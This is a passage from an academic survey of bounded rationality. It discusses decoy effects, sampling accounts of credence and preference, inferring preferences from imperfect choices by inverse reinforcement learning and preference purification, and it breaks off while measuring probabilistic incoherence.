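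The model does worse with *phantom decoys*, attractive options that turn out to be unavailable. If X loses to the phantom, its expected value in the simplest case falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so people should move away from X. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer found this with gambles, but when Pettibone and Wedell used consumer products, people more often moved towards X. In one of their experiments, 79 of 262 people reliably did so, 27 moved away and the rest showed no clear pattern. Howes and colleagues suggest that the 27 were choosing rationally, but the other 235 are evidence against the model as an account of how most people choose.

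It is also questionable to call the original effect rational, because a decoy is informative only if nobody designed it. If a shop stocks a slightly worse version of X in order to sell X, X's superiority to that version is no evidence that X is good, and X's expected value should stay at 1/2. Experimenters design their decoys in the same way. People may be following a habit that works well when options turn up by chance. That would make the habit rational, but their choices in the laboratory could still be mistakes.

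The effect varies from person to person, and Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank attributes partly explain which choices they reverse.

### Credence as a tendency to imagine

In this model, the agent's estimates are noisy readings of the value of a gamble. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* (2016), Icard suggests that a person's credence in an event is often just her mind's tendency to produce that event when it runs its internal model of the situation. The samples need not be readings of a separate, underlying credence. The walker's credence of 0.6 in rain would then be her tendency to imagine rain six times out of ten when she pictures the afternoon.

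This would explain how people can have so many credences. Someone who hears that a room has a window and a lamp will think it probably has a chair, but if she hears instead that it has a stove and a sink, she will think it probably doesn't. With these five items there are 32 possible rooms and, by Icard's count, 80 conditional probabilities. With 40 items there are over a trillion rooms, so nobody could store a number for each.

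Icard shows how a small network could do this. It has a switch for each of the five items and a weight for each of the ten pairs, which is positive if the two items tend to go together. The network repeatedly picks a switch at random and turns it on with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), where s is the sum of its weights with the switches that are already on. The weight between stove and sink is 1.1, so if only the sink is on, the stove comes on with probability 0.75. After enough steps, the switches represent one imagined room. Although the network does not store either percentage, 81 per cent of the imagined rooms have a chair if we keep the window and lamp on throughout, and 24 per cent do if we keep the stove and sink on instead.

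A simpler illustration is the *Galton box*, in which pebbles fall through rows of pegs and pile up in the shape of a bell curve. Each pebble's final position is a random sample from that curve, yet the box contains no description of the curve.

The agent decides by imagining a few cases and picking the act with the highest total utility across them. If the walker imagines one afternoon, she takes her umbrella 60 per cent of the time. If she imagines three, she leaves it at home only when at least two are dry, so she takes it about 65 per cent of the time.

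Icard counts a tendency like this as a credence only if it reflects how things look to the person, responds to evidence and combines with her utilities to guide what she does. She need not be able to detect it by introspection. He does not think every judgement works this way. If a die has five red faces and one green, people asked to guess the next throw say red every time, whereas someone who relied on a single sample would say green one time in six.

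### One model with two sets of labels

Aronowitz adapts the model of Howes and colleagues so that the agent perceives its own ranking of outcomes with noise, and she interprets the result in two ways. On the *structural* model, the agent's preferences are the underlying ranking, which it perceives only noisily. On the *dispositional* model, which she bases on Icard's account of credence, the agent's preferences are its dispositions to produce samples. The calculations and choices are the same in both models.

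Suppose the diner's underlying ranking puts eggplant above Xi'an noodles. When only those two dishes are on the menu, she orders eggplant on 55 evenings out of 100. When Lanzhou noodles are added, she orders eggplant on 45 evenings and Xi'an noodles on 55. If the structural model is right, she preferred eggplant on all 200 evenings and ordered something she liked less on 100 of them. If the dispositional model is right, her preferences changed with the menu, and she ordered in line with them every time.

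Aronowitz compares the two agents by three standards that an ideal agent meets:

| Standard | Structural agent | Dispositional agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its preferences satisfy IIA | Yes | No |
| It does the best it can with the information it can access | Yes | No |
| Its choices always reflect its preferences | No | Yes |

She adds that applying IIA to a disposition may be a category mistake, because a disposition is not a ranking. But a ranking derived from the few, often biased samples the agent tends to draw would usually differ from the underlying ranking and would not typically satisfy IIA.

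The verdicts on how well each agent uses its information are less convincing. The structural agent does as well as it can because its decision-making part receives only noisy samples. The dispositional agent has no such internal barrier, so an ideal observer could work out its implicit ranking and choose more consistently than it does. Aronowitz tentatively suggests that this would be better by the agent's own standards. But both agents draw the same samples with the same effort, and neither can draw an unlimited number. If limited access excuses the structural agent, limited sampling should excuse the dispositional one. This objection does not affect the disagreement about IIA and about acting on one's preferences, which follows directly from what we call a preference.

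Some judgements do not depend on the labels. When a theorist supplies the utilities, as in an experiment where participants earn points, both agents get the same score for performance minus a penalty for thinking. Similarly, an 83 per cent chance of $12 in one of Wedell's gambles is worth $9.96 on average, whatever the gambler thinks, so someone who only wants to maximise her average winnings can be wrong about which gamble is better. The labels matter when the utilities have to be the agent's own, as with the diner, because there is no such figure for how much the diner likes eggplant.

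### Why the ideal agent is no guide

Aronowitz argues that we can't choose between the readings by finding out what preferences are in an ideal agent and looking for the same thing in the diner, because an ideal agent has no inner workings. Decision theorists specify what it would do in every situation and have no reason to specify how it would do it.

She supports this by looking at the arguments for the ideal. The traveller with cyclical preferences loses money whatever mental process leads her to accept the trades. A *Dutch book* argument similarly shows that someone with incoherent credences would accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

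An argument by the philosopher James Joyce seems more concerned with what is in the mind. Suppose an urn contains coins with every possible bias, and a person draws one without knowing anything about how common each bias is. Giving heads a credence of 1/2 would mean treating this coin like an ordinary fair one, and Joyce thinks a single precise number represents her as knowing more than she does. But Aronowitz argues that for an ideal agent, having more information just means being able to act differently in different situations. For example, after seeing ten heads in a row, it might bet heavily on another if the coin came from the urn, but not if it knew the coin was fair.

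She compares this with the theory of computation. An ordinary Turing machine can compute everything that a non-deterministic one can, so they are equivalent if we care only about which functions they compute. But the ordinary machine may need far more steps, so the difference in how they work matters once time is limited. This is why the question about preferences arises when we move from ideal agents to bounded ones.

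### The bias towards rational explanations

Perhaps we could instead choose the reading that puts the agent closer to the ideal. The structural agent meets two of the three standards and the dispositional agent meets only one, but comparing these totals assumes that the standards matter equally. Aronowitz sees no principled way to weigh having consistent preferences against acting on one's preferences.

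She also warns against preferring a theory because it makes people look more rational, even if we could measure the difference. A small difference would be a weak reason to prefer either theory. A large difference would be a worse reason, because the choice of theory would then largely determine how rational people appear, which is what the research was supposed to find out.

Aronowitz once heard a researcher defend the preference for theories that show behaviour to be rational by asking whether a psychological theory without this feature explains behaviour at all. Scientists do prefer theories that explain more. She replies that preferring them is legitimate when scientists want to know how to explain something, but not when they are trying to find out whether it has an explanation of that kind. Psychologists who disagree about which behaviour is rational are still trying to find out whether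 the behaviour has such an explanation.

Howes and colleagues illustrate the danger when they conclude that preference reversals are evidence that people maximise value within the limits of their nervous systems. They also note that many cruder ways of combining estimates with rankings would produce reversals. The reversals are therefore compatible with maximising value, but they are weak evidence for it unless we already favour the rational explanation.

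This warning does not rule out starting with a rational model and testing it, as researchers did with memory and anchoring.

### What experiments and brain scans can settle

The two readings predict the same choices, so experiments on choices alone cannot decide between them. Such experiments can only separate theories that differ in what the agent does. For instance, Powell (2023), *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, examines two explanations of why people's stated probabilities break the laws of probability. Both are structural, since the underlying credences are coherent and the errors enter when people make explicit judgements. In one, the judgement is noisy, and in the other, the "Bayesian sampler", people reason from a small mental sample.

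Zhu (2020) reports that these explanations predict the same average judgements about simple events and about combinations with "and" or "or", but different ones about conditional probabilities. In two new experiments, the sampler fitted the averages better. This helps identify the mechanism, but even if the sampler is correct, it remains unclear whether the credence is the distribution behind the samples or the tendency to draw them.

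Both structural and dispositional theorists can explain an experiment by Vul and Pashler that Icard describes. They asked people to estimate quantities twice and found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The benefit was greater when the guesses were three weeks apart. Each guess therefore seems to express only part of what the person knows. A structural theorist can say that she has a stable credence that she accesses only partly each time, and a dispositional theorist can say that she has a stable tendency that produces both guesses.

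Brain research looks more promising. If neuroscientists found a ranking of dishes in the diner's brain, it would be needlessly complicated to identify her preferences with a disposition instead. But Aronowitz points out that the structural model does not require the brain to contain such a ranking. A ranking is only one of many equivalent ways to describe what an ideal agent would do, so it would be surprising if the brain used the same one as economists.

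Even one of the clearest neural results can be interpreted in more than one way. Yang and Shadlen trained monkeys to look left or right for a reward after seeing a series of shapes, each of which made one side more likely to pay off. As each shape appeared, the firing rates of certain neurons rose and fell with the logarithm of the odds. This looks like an explicit record of a credence, though Icard notes that the neurons may only summarise calculations done elsewhere in the brain, perhaps by sampling.

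Aronowitz concludes that we need a theory of what makes something in the brain a preference before any such finding could decide the matter.

### When an inner state counts as a belief or a desire

Icard offers part of such a theory in *Resource Rationality*. Any agent that does more than react to its surroundings must have inner states that link what it perceives to what it does, and these states are representations in a minimal sense. A state is a representation in the stronger sense that philosophers usually intend only if it is fairly stable and the agent can exploit a relation between it and something in the world.

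An internal state may affect behavior without being a belief or a desire. Some cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving objects, and their activity makes the frog shoot out its tongue. This activity both indicates a fly and triggers the response, so we cannot divide it into a belief that a fly is there and a desire to eat it. Icard thinks a belief-like state tracks how things are, can persist when those things are out of sight, may combine information from several sources, and tends to play a part in many different decisions. He thinks desire-like states are useful because they let an agent be flexible about which goals to pursue.

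If a state should play a part in many decisions, we can test for the diner's preferences by looking at her choices in different settings. Suppose she pays more for a takeaway when it contains eggplant, cooks it at home and recommends it to friends. Suppose also that being in a hurry makes each of these choices more erratic without changing the general pattern. Her disposition to produce samples would vary between settings, but a single ranking would help explain her choices in all of them. That would be a good reason to identify her preferences with the ranking. If her apparent ranking were different in every setting, the structural theorist would have no stable ranking to identify with her preferences. Her case would then fit the view in *Local Choices* (Vlaev, 2018) that rational explanations hold within a context and that explaining how people move between contexts requires a separate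 theory.

This test only partly solves the problem. If the agent made all these decisions using the same sampler with the same amount of noise, the ranking and the disposition would explain them equally well.

An agent may also have no separate beliefs and desires. Icard mentions Gershman and Daw's suggestion that the brain might directly encode the expected utility of each option. Such an agent could assign a value of 5 to taking an umbrella and 4 to leaving it without having separate states for the chance of rain and the unpleasantness of getting wet. Both readings would then depend on parts that the agent does not have.

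### Why simplicity decides only extreme cases

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by asking which is simpler or explains more. Aronowitz thinks this works in extreme cases. If a diner's orders varied wildly with the lighting, the waiter and the length of the menu, a structural theorist could still say that she has a fixed ranking of the dishes. But the part of her that decides would have almost no access to that ranking, and noise would explain nearly everything she did. Aronowitz calls this the "tiny agent" model. It seems better to say that her preferences depend on the context.

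A diner at the other extreme orders eggplant 99 times out of 100, whatever else is on offer. Describing her as disposed to take an enormous number of samples before each order would add almost nothing to the claim that she prefers eggplant.

Most people are between these extremes. They reverse some choices but are too successful for their behaviour to be mostly noise. Psychologists also disagree about how consistent people are, so they may not be able to tell how close a given person is to either extreme. Simplicity might still favour different readings for different kinds of choice. A person could have a stable preference for tea over coffee but only a shifting disposition when choosing among twenty similar paints.

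### Biased samples, memories and changing tastes

The problem also affects credences. If the agent takes enough samples, noise disappears but some biases remain. The more biased the sampling method, the further its results are from the underlying distribution.

Icard discusses a walker who sees a snake and first imagines that it is dangerous, though poisonous snakes are rare where she is. Lieder and two colleagues proposed in 2014 that the mind deliberately samples extreme outcomes more often than they occur. They calculated that a driver who imagined the results of texting at the wheel in proportion to their real frequency would need about 700 million samples for an even chance of thinking of a disaster. With the biased method, a single sample would bring a disaster to mind more than 99 per cent of the time.

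Suppose the walker's underlying distribution gives the snake a 0.01 probability of being dangerous, but she imagines danger 60 per cent of the time. Going closer is worth 1 to her if the snake is harmless and −50 if it is dangerous, and keeping away is worth 0. If we treat 0.01 as her credence, going closer has an expected utility of 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, so she makes a mistake by keeping away. If we treat 0.6 as her credence, going closer has an expected utility of 0.4 − 30 = −29.6, so she is right to keep away, and her mistake is having a credence far higher than the evidence supports.

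Icard asks what the sample would be "overweighted" relative to if credences just are sampling tendencies. He leans towards saying that her credence in danger really is high, because she reacts as if it is. He also recognizes that not everything a person imagines can count as a credence. If she keeps picturing the snake reciting Shakespeare, this will not affect what she does, so she does not thereby have a credence that the snake might recite it.

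However, his appeal to what guides action does not always support the dispositional reading. Suppose the walker imagines danger too often but gives each thought of it less weight to correct for the bias. The figure of 0.01 would then influence her decision, and it would be the better candidate for her credence.

The choice is easier in some cases. Psychologists have modelled people who learn a new theory as drawing samples from the space of possible theories. Nobody has all those theories stored in her head, so Aronowitz thinks the dispositional reading is clearly better there. This reasoning doesn't extend to tastes, which must be in the person if they exist at all.

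Two theories of memory raise a similar question, although Aronowitz admits that it would take some work to express them in the same mathematics. On one theory, the brain stores a trace of an event and later decodes it. On the other, people construct the episode afresh each time they recall it. If a man misremembers his wedding, then on the first theory he has failed to read an accurate record, but on the second there may be no record to read.

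It is also hard to tell what someone's preferences are when her choices change over time. Suppose a woman wants to live in a city when she is 20 and in the country when she is 50. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses the view that she has had one true set of utilities all along and gradually discovers it, and the view that her utilities stay the same but produce different behaviour in different circumstances. A third possibility is that her values have changed. The difference matters if, at 20, she has to decide whether to buy a cottage for later. If she has one hidden set of utilities, she should try to find out what it is, but if her values will change, she has to decide how much weight to give to wants she does not yet have.

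Even the ordinary softmax rule can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard describes an old interpretation in which a person's utilities vary randomly between choices and she always picks what she likes best at that moment. Her choices would then perfectly reflect her preferences at the time, but she would have no lasting preferences.

### Norms for imperfect agents

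Aronowitz thinks the solution will have to come from new kinds of norms that apply to imperfect agents and do not follow from the ideal. They might concern efficiency, partial coherence or how an agent learns. She does not state any of these norms in detail or use one to settle the diner's case.

Icard's account of credence provides a possible example. Tendencies to produce samples obey the probability axioms automatically, so it makes no sense to tell people to make them coherent. But people can still misuse them. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people judged that an English word is more likely to end in "ing" than to have "n" as its second-last letter. This is impossible, because every word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its second-last letter. Icard suggests that people may have searched for examples of each kind separately and found the "ing" words easier to recall. If so, their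 mistake was to use two searches when they should have used one. A norm about which mental search to use for which question would be irrelevant to an ideal agent, which never has to search.

It is less obvious how such norms would help us decide what to call a preference. We could test the advice that each reading supports. If the diner has a hidden ranking, it makes sense to advise her to imagine each dish several more times before she orders. If diners who did this enjoyed their meals more and regretted fewer orders, that would suggest they had been missing something about their own tastes. If the extra thought made their orders more consistent but their dinners no better, there would be little point in calling the underlying ranking what they really want.

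This is only indirect evidence, because people can prefer things for reasons other than enjoyment, and a dispositional theorist could accept that larger samples lead to better dinners. But it tests the labels against something other than the choices that both readings already predict. Without such a check, appealing to the new norms would be circular, since a theorist could pick the norm that suits her favourite reading and then use it to defend that reading.

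### Whether there is anything to find out

One could also reply that no fact makes one reading right and the other wrong. This might appeal to philosophers who think that what someone believes and desires depends on how an interpreter would best make sense of what they do. On this view, the two models are like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature.

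The comparison is not quite right, because the same day is always warmer on both temperature scales, whereas the diner satisfies IIA in only one of the two models. Someone who thinks there is no fact about which model is correct therefore has to say there is no fact about whether the diner satisfies IIA. Aronowitz regards this as a serious problem, since approximate rationality was meant to specify in what way people are rational.

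But this drawback is limited. At the extremes, simplicity favours one reading, and in some other cases we may find a ranking that explains a person's behaviour in many settings. For someone in the middle, "preference" may be too vague to apply to one part of the model and not the other, just as "bald" is too vague to settle every case. We could then say that the diner satisfies IIA in her underlying ranking and violates it in her dispositions, and that there is no further question about which is really her preferences. We could still find out how often the decoy changes her order, how much effort it would take her to be more consistent, and whether making that effort would leave her happier with her dinner.

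## Inferring what an imperfect agent wants

To help the diner, or to judge whether she ordered well, an observer needs to know how much she likes each dish, but can usually see only what she orders. The observer then has to work out which utilities, given her limits, would have led to those choices. Economists do a simple version of this, called *revealed preference*, by assuming that people choose what they like best. Computer scientists call the task *inverse reinforcement learning* and hope to use it to teach machines what people want. They usually assume that people choose well apart from some random error.

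### Strength of preference and noise

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee on 88 per cent of mornings. Under the softmax rule derived earlier, the odds that she chooses tea are e<sup>β × gap</sup>, where the gap is the difference in utility between the two drinks and a higher β means less random choices. Taking logarithms gives

gap = (1/β) ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2/β

We can infer only the product of β, which measures how carefully she chooses, and the gap, which measures how much more she likes tea, from her choices. If the product is 2, β may be 1 and the gap 2, meaning she likes tea much more but chooses carelessly, or β may be 2 and the gap 1, meaning she likes it slightly more and chooses carefully.

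We can still compare her own tastes if β stays the same, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. If she also chooses tea over cocoa 73 per cent of the time, the product for that pair is about 1, so she prefers tea to coffee twice as strongly as she prefers it to cocoa. But the comparison fails if she is half asleep when she chooses between tea and coffee but wide awake when she chooses between tea and cocoa. It also fails between people, because someone else who chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time might care half as much about the difference, or care equally and choose more carelessly.

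The formula even allows β to be negative. With a β of −1 and a gap of −2, she would prefer coffee but still choose tea 88 per cent of the time, because she would tend to choose what she likes less. Her choices do not rule this out, but nobody would believe it, because we assume that people tend to choose what they like.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into two parts. A *reward function* specifies how much she values each act in each situation. A *planner*, which includes all her skills, biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer has to work out both parts from her behaviour.

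Suppose the walker always takes her umbrella when it is cloudy and always leaves it at home when it is clear. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: does whatever has the highest reward | 1 for taking it under cloud or leaving it under a clear sky, 0 for anything else | Takes it only when cloudy |
| Perverse: does whatever has the lowest reward | −1 for those same acts, 0 for anything else | Takes it only when cloudy |
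| Fixed: follows the rule "take it only when cloudy", whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Takes it only when cloudy |

Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Every reward function fits her behaviour when paired with the fixed planner. Whatever it does, a machine that is supposed to serve her would therefore fall short of the best result under some of these reward functions by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

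### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the walker generates her behaviour when we apply its planner to its reward function. A program for her behaviour therefore need be only slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair.
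2. A short addition turns a program for her behaviour into any of the three pairs above. For the first, we add an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever that program does and 0 to everything else.
3. All three pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits can be.

A realistic account of her would probably be longer, because it has to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. To describe one of these people, we would have to know how much of her offer came from the number and how much from her liking for chocolate, and we can't work that out from the offer alone.

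Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and call its conclusion a conjecture. But even if the conjecture were false and the realistic account were the simplest of all, simplicity would give little reason to prefer it. Putting a minus sign in front of both its parts produces an account that is almost as simple, in which the walker hates being dry and is very bad at getting wet.

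Counting the program's running time in the measure of simplicity does not exclude the fixed planner, which runs as fast as the behaviour it copies. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which a walker follows a fixed rule on weekdays and plans perfectly at weekends.

Aronowitz can still be right that we can sometimes use simplicity to identify which part of a model represents the agent's preferences. Both of her readings of the diner already assume that the diner tends to order what she likes, which rules out the perverse planner before we consider simplicity.

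### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* that observation alone cannot supply. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave the choice of assumptions to later work, but some would clearly help. If we assume that the walker gets what she wants more often than she would by acting at random, we exclude the perverse planner and the fixed planner with no rewards. If we also assume that she cares about outcomes such as staying dry, and not about the acts themselves, we can no longer assign her a reward for whatever she happens to do. When a clear morning ends in a downpour, we would have to say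 that she misjudged the weather.

Shared judgements about what is rational are only a partial guide to what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who relied on such judgements would infer different utilities depending on whom she asked and when.

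Resource rationality could instead supply the assumption that people do as well as they can within their limits. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the idea that many biases were the best use of limited computation in the environments where our ancestors lived. They object that this treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, when the two differ. A couple who use contraception, for example, are not making a mistake about how to have more children.

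As with the just-so stories, a theorist who makes this assumption can find utilities to fit almost any behaviour, so the fit is no evidence that people are rational.

Another way to break the tie is to look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting as if he had them, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

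This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else, and the parts of a brain have no labels. Still, evidence about the process can help. Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014), in their *Introduction* to a set of papers on bounded rationality, report that the economists Manzini and Mariotti recommend supplementing data on choices with survey answers and physiological measurements. In one of Manzini and Mariotti's models, a person first settles on a type of restaurant, such as Mexican, and then picks the best one of that type. If she never goes to the Thai restaurant next door, she may dislike it or may never have considered it, and we could ask her which is true.

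### Fixing the goal and inferring the limits

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) accept that an observer has to make some assumptions about an agent, but argue that she need not assume it is perfectly rational. Their method lets her choose which parts of the model to fix and which to estimate. For instance, she can specify what a doctor should aim for and estimate how the doctor's behaviour departs from the best way of achieving it.

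They tried this on simulated doctors. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70 per cent of the time. A test subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36. After two positive results, the probability of illness is 0.845, so diagnosing illness adds about 2.9 on average. After three, the probability is 0.927 and the diagnosis adds about 6.6. An unbiased doctor waits for the third result.

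Two biased doctors stop after the second test. One overreacts to each result, and the other weighs the results correctly but settles for less certainty. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats both as rational, so it attributes their haste to their values. It estimates that the first doctor considers a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as bad as a correct one is good, and the second 2.6 times, when the true figure is 3.6. Both estimates are too low, and they are too close together to distinguish the doctors. Given the true utilities, Jarrett and colleagues' method identified each doctor's bias.

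Jarrett and colleagues also applied their method to the records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, looking at when doctors ordered brain scans. The doctors seemed less optimistic about patients who were over 75, were female or had a genetic risk factor. But to get this result, Jarrett and colleagues had to assume how much a scan costs and how much certainty is worth. If doctors valued certainty more for older patients, that difference in values would wrongly appear as a difference in optimism. Jarrett and colleagues describe their results only as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, which seems right.

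Estimating goals and limits together is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This is possible when a bias affects choices in ways that a preference would not. If a man orders salad for next week but always takes cake today, short-sightedness explains both choices, but a steady liking for cake does not. The method needs a list of possible biases, and the observer has already excluded the possibility that the man pursues what he likes least.

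### Agents that forget

Random error is also a poor description of someone who acts sensibly on a false belief. A woman may search the kitchen twice for her phone because she has forgotten that she left it in the car. An observer who knows where the phone is, and assumes that she does too, might wrongly conclude that she wants something else from the kitchen.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model agents of this kind in *More Than Irrational*. Their agent forms its beliefs by reasoning correctly from an unreliable memory, then usually does what would be best if those beliefs were true. The observer knows the agent's goal, how the environment works and the way memories decay, but has to infer how fast they decay and what the agent currently believes.

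The test was a simulated maze shaped like a T. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent earns a reward for reaching the arm of the T with the matching object, with more for arriving sooner. At every step, each of its memories of the object disappears with probability θ. The best behaviour depends on θ:

- With perfect memory (θ = 0), the agent looks at the object once and goes straight to the correct arm.
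- At 0.4, it looks for longer before it leaves, so that it has several memories to rely on.
- At 0.7, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check.
- At 1, it doesn't bother to look, and turns at random.

The observer starts with 11 equally likely values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After each move, it simulates what the agent might remember and believe under each value and calculates how likely the move would be. It then gives more weight to the values that made the move likely.

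After 100 steps, the estimate of θ was wrong by 0.0087 on average. The error had fallen by 90 per cent after 45 steps. In one run where the true value was 0.4, the observer was slow to rule out 0.6 because the two values produce similar behaviour. Zhu and colleagues also trained an artificial assistant to use these estimates. It mostly left agents with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones which way to go.

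These are good results for the estimation method, but they are not evidence that people forget in this way. The simulated agents followed the observer's model exactly, and the true value of θ was always one of the 11 candidates. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple and that both the agent and the observer know the rules of the maze.

The observer also needs to know the goal. An agent that immediately turns at random may have no memory, or it may not care which arm it reaches. Without knowing the goal, the observer could not tell which explanation is right from the agent's behaviour in this maze.

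### Correcting people's preferences

Policymakers often want to give people what they would choose if they made no mistakes. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein suggest arranging choices to make people better off by their own judgement. Their standard is what people would decide with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls the attempt to reconstruct such preferences *preference purification* and argues that it rests on a mistaken picture of people.

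Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose a method for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about medical gambles, but her answers are inconsistent with expected utility theory. The doctor estimates how much extra weight the patient gives to losses and how she distorts probabilities, removes both effects, and uses the remaining utilities to choose the treatment.

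Suppose an operation has an even chance of adding two healthy years to a patient's life or taking one away, and her answers imply that she weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Leaving distorted probabilities aside, the operation is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 1 = −0.125 to her, so she would refuse it. A doctor who removes the extra weight on losses values it at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and operates. This is right if her loss aversion is a mistake, but it overrides her wishes if she really does care more about losing a year than gaining one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the doctor has put loss aversion in the planner when it might belong in the reward function.

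Infante and colleagues describe an experiment with the same ambiguity. Students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

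Preference purification requires an answer about what a person wants that doesn't depend on how the choice is presented. Infante and colleagues argue that its defenders therefore treat each person as an *inner rational agent*, with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. This resembles the structural model of the diner, which assumes a fixed ranking behind noisy choices. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has explained how the inner agent is supposed to reason its way to its preferences.

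To show why this matters, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination to take whichever is more prominent, and his choice depends on the display just as Joe's does. If a rational agent must have a definite preference, SuperReasoner might have to invent one, and there would be no reason to attribute it to Joe.

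Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier. If two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, someone who picks the more expensive one has almost certainly made a mistake. The cake case is different because it has no such objective ranking of the options.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can use ordinary evidence to identify some purified preferences of the person as a whole, without supposing that there is an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer that his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and that he would choose the fruit if he were fully rational.

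In their rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain that they accused economists only of proceeding as if there were an inner agent, not of believing in a literal one. They also question whether Joe's regret is good evidence of what he wants. He regrets eating the cake when he looks in the mirror and is not hungry. But in the cafeteria, if he could have afforded only the fruit, he might have regretted leaving some of his money at home. He cares about health and about small pleasures, and how he balances them depends on where he is. Hausman can side with Joe at the mirror only by assuming that Joe reasons badly in the cafeteria.

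If we define Joe's purified preferences only as the ones he would have if he were consistent, without describing a process that would produce them, the cafeteria's owner can't use the definition to decide whether to put the cake or the fruit in front. Joe could become consistent by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit.

Hausman himself has since argued, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), that the standard used in *Nudge* conflicts with the finding that people have no stable ranking of their options. Infante and colleagues seem right that there is no general reason to expect a stable preference beneath choices that vary with the context, but there may sometimes be one. The owner could ask Joe which display he would like, once after lunch and again when he is hungry and can smell the cake. If he asked for the fruit in front both times,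 she would have good evidence that he wants help resisting the cake. If his answer changed with his appetite, she would have to choose the display on other grounds, such as his health.

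## Measuring how far an agent falls short of the ideal

A customer who takes whichever dessert is in front and a diner who changes her mind about eggplant once in a hundred evenings both fall short of the ideal agent, but the diner seems obviously closer to it. To justify that judgement, a theorist needs a way to measure the shortfall and a reason to think a smaller one is better. Philosophers have tried to supply both for credences, and economists have developed measures for choices.

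### The price of incoherence

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that a parcel will arrive today and a credence of 0.5 that it will not. A bookmaker offers her two bets, one that pays 1 if the parcel arrives and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. She considers 0.7 and 0.5 fair prices, so she buys both bets for a total of 1.2. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses 0.2 whether or not the parcel arrives.

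The sure loss is a natural measure of her incoherence, but it doubles if the bookmaker doubles the bets, so the theorist has to fix the stakes. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane considered dividing the loss by the sum of all the stakes, which gives 0.2/2 = 0.1, and dividing it by the largest single stake, which gives 0.2. The two measures can rank people differently. Suppose a man has credences in ten unrelated claims and their negations, and each pair adds up to 1.1. A bookmaker who sells him all twenty bets is certain to take 1 from him. Dividing by the sum of the stakes gives 0.05, which makes him half as incoherent as the woman. Dividing by the largest stake gives 1, which makes him five times as incoherent. The results differ because dividing by the largest stake adds up all of a person's mistakes, while dividing by the sum of the stakes picks out only the worst one.

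We can also measure how far her credences are from the nearest coherent ones. If distance is the sum of the squared differences, the nearest pair is 0.6 and 0.4, at a distance of 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.02.

We can measure accuracy in a similar way, by counting a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0 and adding up the squares of her errors. If the parcel arrives, her error is 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 0.34. The table compares her with people who have other credences about the parcel:

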